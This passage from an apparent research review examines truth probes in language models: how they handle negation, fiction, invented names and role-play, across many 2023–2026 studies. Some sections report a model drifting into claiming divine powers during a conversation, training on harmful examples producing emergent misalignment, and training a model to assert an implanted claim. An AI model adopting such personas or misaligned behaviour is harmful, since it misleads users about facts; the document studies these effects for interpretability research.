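The hypothesis may still be right. Websites that promote one conspiracy theory plausibly often promote others, and careful reference works plausibly get most things right. Testing the hypothesis would require many documents with every assertion fact-checked. Refutations would be an exception to the general tendency. A page headed "Ten myths about vaccines" pairs ten false claims with ten true ones, so a false claim there is likely to be followed by a true one. To use the general tendency without misreading such pages,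 a model would also have to detect which claims the writer endorses.

### When the common answer is wrong

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that usually follows it, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. For most simple facts, the most frequent attribute is also the correct one, since people write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" far more often than anything else. But most of the documents in Dolma that take a side on magnet therapy for arthritis support it. If a network stored that majority view, the accurate documents would not match it, and the network would become less confident about the rest of their text. The mechanism would also treat the fictional statement "Holmes lives in Baker Street" like a true one, because it matches what the network has stored.

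A more capable model might judge a claim by the accuracy of the claims that appear with it. If articles that deny the benefits of magnets are right about everything else the model can check, while those that promote magnets are often wrong, the model would have a reason to prefer the denial, even though it is the minority view. This possibility is the most attractive feature of both hypotheses, but neither set of experiments shows it happening. In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, false attributes are random, so no particular falsehood becomes more common than the truth.

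Random errors are also the easiest kind to reject. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* describes networks trained on mathematics problems that each appeared once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A network's score is the share of probability it gives to the right solution out of all the solutions considered, so a network that only reproduced the frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a network of 86 million parameters scored 59%, a modest preference for the truth, and smaller ones showed no preference. When a consistent false rule produced the errors, the score was 49%. In one variant with a different false rule, the network slightly favoured the right solution, at 56%, so consistency may not be the whole explanation.

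The common answer can also be wrong when a fact changes. In a later stage of their experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each invented fact with a new one and continued training, without any text stating that the old answer was no longer true. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct when shown them. In a linguist's terms, the new answer preempted the old one in what the models said but not in what they judged acceptable.

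Explicit denials could supply that information, even for claims they don't mention. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model could use fact-checkers' verdicts on a small number of statements in the pretraining data to sort the rest. A model that had learned from fact-checks that a few famous claims were false could recognise the pages that assert them and give less weight to the other claims on those pages. The verdicts would also show which of two consistent groups of sources is truthful, which the equations in the arithmetic experiment left open. Because a few verdicts would be enough, it wouldn't matter much that fact-checkers concentrate on well-known myths. Neither study tested this suggestion, since neither included such verdicts in its training data.

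## What truth probes detect in negated and fictional statements

Truth probes supplied much of the evidence that models develop a distinction between true and false statements during training, and that they can come to represent implanted claims as true. But a probe may succeed by detecting a feature that usually accompanies truth. Negation, fiction and role-play help to test for this, because in these cases the feature and truth may not occur together.

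### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers give a model many short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". They usually record its activations at the full stop, when it has read the whole statement. In one layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, h. A typical probe computes

p = σ(w · (h − μ)),

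where μ is the average of h over the training statements, w is a list of weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The truth direction is the direction of w.

The usual score for a probe is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every true statement below every false one.

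A probe could score high on statements about cities for several reasons. The sentence about France is true, but "Paris" and "France" also often occur together, and "France" is the more probable word after "Paris is in". The table shows what reading a probe would give for other statements under each explanation.

| What the probe detects | "Paris is not in Japan" | "Holmes lives in Baker Street" | "Vaccines cause autism" |
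|---|---|---|---|
| Truth about the real world | True | False | False |
| Truth in whatever setting the statement belongs to | True | True | False |
| Likelihood of the wording | Unclear | True | Probably true |
| Association between the terms | False | True | True |

A probe might also detect the answer that the situation calls for, which matters when a model plays a role.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to recognise true statements from a model's activations, and Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to do this without labelling which statements were true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then presented evidence that a single direction in the activations separated true from false statements across different topics and sentence structures. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same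 statements.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their account, a statement shifts the activations by roughly

t·g + t·s·m,

where g and m are two directions. The product t·s is 1 whenever the city and country belong together, as in "Paris is in France" but also in the false statement "Paris is not in France". So g carries truth, and m carries whether the two names match.

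Among affirmative statements, truth and matching always agree, so a probe trained on them learns roughly g + m. A negated statement shifts the activations by t(g − m). If g and m are at right angles, the probe's reading is

(g + m) · t(g − m) = t(|g|² − |m|²).

The reading has the right sign only if the truth component is the larger of the two.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured both components in a Llama model with 32 layers. At layer 7, matching accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and truth itself for about 10%. The formula then predicts a reversed reading, and a probe trained on affirmative statements did score close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two components were about equal. In the middle layers truth became dominant, and the probe worked on both kinds of statement.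 The scores near 0 mean that the early probes detect whether the names match. The paper suggests that they just detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, but a probe that responded only to the word "not" would score 0.5.

A model can learn that "Paris" matches "France" entirely from positive evidence, much as the simple network trained by Ravfogel and colleagues did, so the signal in the early layers isn't evidence that denials or labels shaped it. The later layers show that the model can apply "not" to what it has stored, which it must do to use a refutation, but they don't show how reading a refutation during training affects the stored association.

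### What changes when developers fine-tune a model

The failure also depends on the model, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, and compared probes with the models' own answers. The tests included 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (Bokaro is in India).

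For two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, Laubrock also applied a probe trained on simple affirmative statements to the negated ones. The table gives the chance, calculated from Laubrock's sensitivity scores, that a true negated statement ranked above a false one. For the models' own answers, statements are ranked by how strongly each model preferred the word "True" to "False".

| Method | OLMo 2, pretrained | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, pretrained | Apertus, fine-tuned |
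|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 18% | 69% | 16% | 98% |
| Probe trained on negated statements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The model's own answers | 71% | 99% | 27% | 100% |

Laubrock concludes that the pretrained models already represented the truth of the negated statements but didn't use it in their answers. The perfect scores in the second row don't establish this. Every statement in that set contains "not", so a probe can succeed by detecting that the city and country don't match, without combining the match with the negation. The first row is more informative because it shows that the direction learned from affirmative statements accounted for "not" only after fine-tuning. Training a probe on both kinds of statement together would better test whether the pretrained models had already combined the match with the negation.

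Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the pretrained ones. In OLMo 2, copying activations only at the statement's words, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82% of the improvement in the answers. In Apertus this never produced more than 23%, and the positions after the statement mattered more. So in OLMo 2 at least, fine-tuning changed how the model represents a negated statement as well as how it answers.

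Labels may have caused the change. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true among the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2, or about 0.3%. Nobody has retrained the model without them, but another experiment in the same study shows that so few could be enough. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model then ranked almost all new news texts correctly, while random labels left it near chance. On short chat messages, however, the correct labels made it worse than chance, because AI-written news and AI-written messages differ from human writing in different ways. A few labels can apparently determine which information a model uses in its answers, but what the model learns from them may not work on other kinds of text.

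These labels were used in fine-tuning, where the model learned to give the verdict itself. Pretraining can also be enough, since the pretrained versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 ranked the negated statements almost perfectly. The study doesn't show which part of their training text produced this ability.

### Suppressing the usual answer

Even recent chatbots can fail when they have to produce an answer under negation rather than judge one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models repeated their answer more often when they were more confident in it.

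Some of these failures may be reasonable guesses about what the user meant. People hardly ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model could treat the "not" as a mistake. Models therefore probably misread ordinary denials less often than these failure rates suggest.

Yoon and colleagues also examined cases in which models did change their answer. In Gemma 3 12B, inserting "not" changed the activations at the end of the prompt similarly regardless of the question. Subtracting this shared change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Without this subtraction, the change leads later layers to retrieve "Madrid" less strongly and promote other answers of the same kind, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues conclude that models suppress the usual answer instead of using it to work out what to exclude.

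If models handle denied myths the same way, the best-known myths will be the hardest to suppress, because their terms are the most strongly associated. But the experiment used correct facts, and a model may have stored a famous myth together with its refutation.

### Fiction

Truth probes classify accepted statements about fiction much as they classify ordinary facts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical behaviour and facts within stories, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so probes trained without fiction could still distinguish correct from incorrect statements about stories.

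A probe for ordinary facts separated correct from incorrect statements about Frodo, which should have been difficult if the model represented both as false. This counts against the idea that models treat everything labeled as fiction as false. We would expect the same result if the probe detects truth within the relevant setting, but also if it detects association or likelihood, since "Frodo" and "Mordor" often occur together.

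The scores compare fictional statements only with one another, so they don't show whether the correct ones rank as high as real facts. The model might still represent all fictional statements as less true. A better test would use claims that are true in a story but false in reality, such as that wizards run a ministry beneath London. A model that had learned what fiction labels mean should represent such a claim differently when the question is about the story than when it is about the real London.

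Ying and colleagues did find some separation between the kinds of truth. After removing the directions that several kinds shared, they could still train probes that worked for only one kind. They then added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model as it processed factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one kind slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. So when the model answers questions, it may hardly use a direction that classifies every kind of statement well.

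In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) compared statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They put 100 statements of one type before a true statement about the real world and asked 21 models whether the last statement was true, false or neither. They then counted how often the models stopped accepting true statements that the models had accepted without the added text.

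For statements about cities, the median rate was 27% after fiction and 51% to 53% after the two types of invented statement. The rate after fiction fell to 17% when the fiction included only statements that are correct in their stories. The pattern was similar for word definitions.

One possible reason is that models have learned from reviews, encyclopedias and other texts that Bikini Bottom belongs to a cartoon, and so treat it as irrelevant to real cities. Another is that a hundred unknown names make a model less likely to treat the conversation as being about the real world. The experiment measures how added text disturbs a model's judgment of real facts, so it gives only indirect evidence about how the model represents the fiction.

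Dies and colleagues also retrained probes with the fictional statements labelled as true. Fewer than 8% of the factual statements that a probe had classified as true then lost that classification, and for statements about cities the figure was below 2%. A probe can thus classify fiction as true with little effect on how it classifies facts. Because the result depends partly on how researchers label their examples, a probe gives only limited evidence of how the model itself represents fiction.

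### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two categories must label every statement true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested such probes on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when the researchers had added a way to signal uncertainty. So when such a probe classifies an unfamiliar claim as false, the model may have no information about it.

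Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" on 16 models. The probes could use every word of a statement, not only the full stop. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, which suggests that the models don't represent falsehood as just the absence of truth. Invented statements also had a distinct signal, and the combined three-way probe worked better on new topics than the two-way probes.

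The third signal might indicate that the model has no evidence for a statement, or that the names in it are unfamiliar. The examples don't separate the two, because every statement in the third group contains unfamiliar names. A claim that a real mayor owns a cello would be a better test, since the model would have seen all the words in training but no evidence either way.

Labels on these statements can't have produced the signal, because nobody had written anything about Staakess. The signal also can't serve as a marker for fiction, because the researchers excluded names from existing stories, and a model has read a great deal about Holmes.

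### Role-play

In role-play, the response a situation calls for can differ from the true one. Ying and colleagues told their model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", then gave it true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because these broke the instruction, so a probe that detected literal truth would score close to 0, and one that detected the expected response would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored around 0.5, so the instruction had largely obscured the signal these probes relied on.

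In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find a more stable truth direction in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on ordinary questions and on the same questions after an announcement that it was "opposite day" and the model should give wrong answers. This training required a direction that followed the facts even when the model was supposed to answer incorrectly.

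They then inserted a conversation in which the model gradually claimed spiritual powers and finally described itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe's readings were roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched with each speaker.

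Stories had a much weaker effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one tested changed them somewhat more. This suggests that an explicit fictional frame helps a model keep a story's claims separate while the story is in its context. But the model's role also differed, since it spoke as the character in the conversations and only narrated the stories. A conversation clearly introduced as a play would help separate the two explanations.

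In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less internal change. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled their probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

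The researchers also tested whether the model defended a claim when challenged and whether it reasoned from the claim in other tasks. The table compares three kinds of training. In the third, training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
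|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on the character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because it concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. The first row is closest to the experiment in which Slocum and colleagues trained a model to pretend that a claim was true, and the results agree. A model can learn to speak in character without much change in how it represents the facts. But three hundred examples are far fewer than their 40,000 documents, and the longer training had a larger effect.

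After training on 300 answers, the claims that a character would have believed scored an average of 0.43. Training had raised this by only 0.05, so the average was about 0.38 beforehand, already well above that of false statements. Many such claims appear as fact in old books and as mistakes in modern ones, so the model may represent them as partly true because its pretraining data included both. But these statements are also longer and more varied than the simple ones used to set the scale, which may affect their scores. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may detect how likely or coherent a statement is rather than belief.

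It isn't clear why Lampinen and colleagues found large changes and Sturgeon and colleagues found small ones. The two studies used different models and read the activations at different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at a "yes" or "no" in the model's own reply, where it is easy to confuse what is true with what the character should say. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read them at the end of a user's statement, although they report similar results when the model makes the statement.

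*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a probe is trained only on truthful behaviour, its success can't show whether it tracks the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are always the same. In its experiments, such probes tracked the truth in the middle layers and reversed only in later layers. This can't fully explain the chakra result, where the reversal appeared as soon as the probe could find a reliable signal, about a third of the way through the network.

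*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that sentences irrelevant to a statement still had a sizeable effect on the statement's position along the truth direction. If a probe's reading changes after a story or a role-play, the change is therefore good evidence about the story or the role only if unrelated text of similar length has a smaller effect.

### The same statement after two prefaces

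Researchers can also look for knowledge of truth in a model's predictions, without a probe. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how probable a statement was after a preface announcing something factual and after one announcing something non-factual. If the two probabilities are q₁ and q₀, the evidence for the statement is

E = ln q₁ − ln q₀,

and, with even odds beforehand, the probability that it is true is 1/(1 + e^−E). Suppose a statement has a probability of one in a million after the factual preface and two in a million after the other. Then E is −0.69 and the statement gets a score of one third. If a famous myth is a thousand times as probable after both prefaces, its score is still one third. The comparison thus removes the advantage that a claim gets from being common, as long as this advantage is the same in both cases. In practice, Srey and colleagues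 also adjusted for length and averaged over five pairs of prefaces.

The method was tested on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. In English, it ranked a true statement above a false one 77.8% of the time. Ranking statements by their plain probability, with no preface, did so 72.5% of the time, so a probe could do fairly well on statements like these by detecting likelihood alone. In Hindi, the figures were only 58.1% and 55.0%.

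The improvement over plain probability shows that the models had learned something about the kind of statement that follows an announcement of falsehood. Next-token prediction rewards this use of labels, though the effect here is modest. The improvement doesn't mean that the models had learned from labels which statements are false. A model that has learned where Paris is and what "false" means could predict a wrong country after the non-factual preface without having been trained on any denial that Paris is in Japan.

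To test whether labels supply such knowledge, researchers could adapt the method Patil and colleagues used for grammar. They would train some models on text with every refutation of certain myths removed, and others on text with the refutations kept but an equal amount of other material about the same subjects removed. If the probes and prefaces identified those myths less accurately only when the refutations were missing, the model would have learned something from the refutations about what is false.
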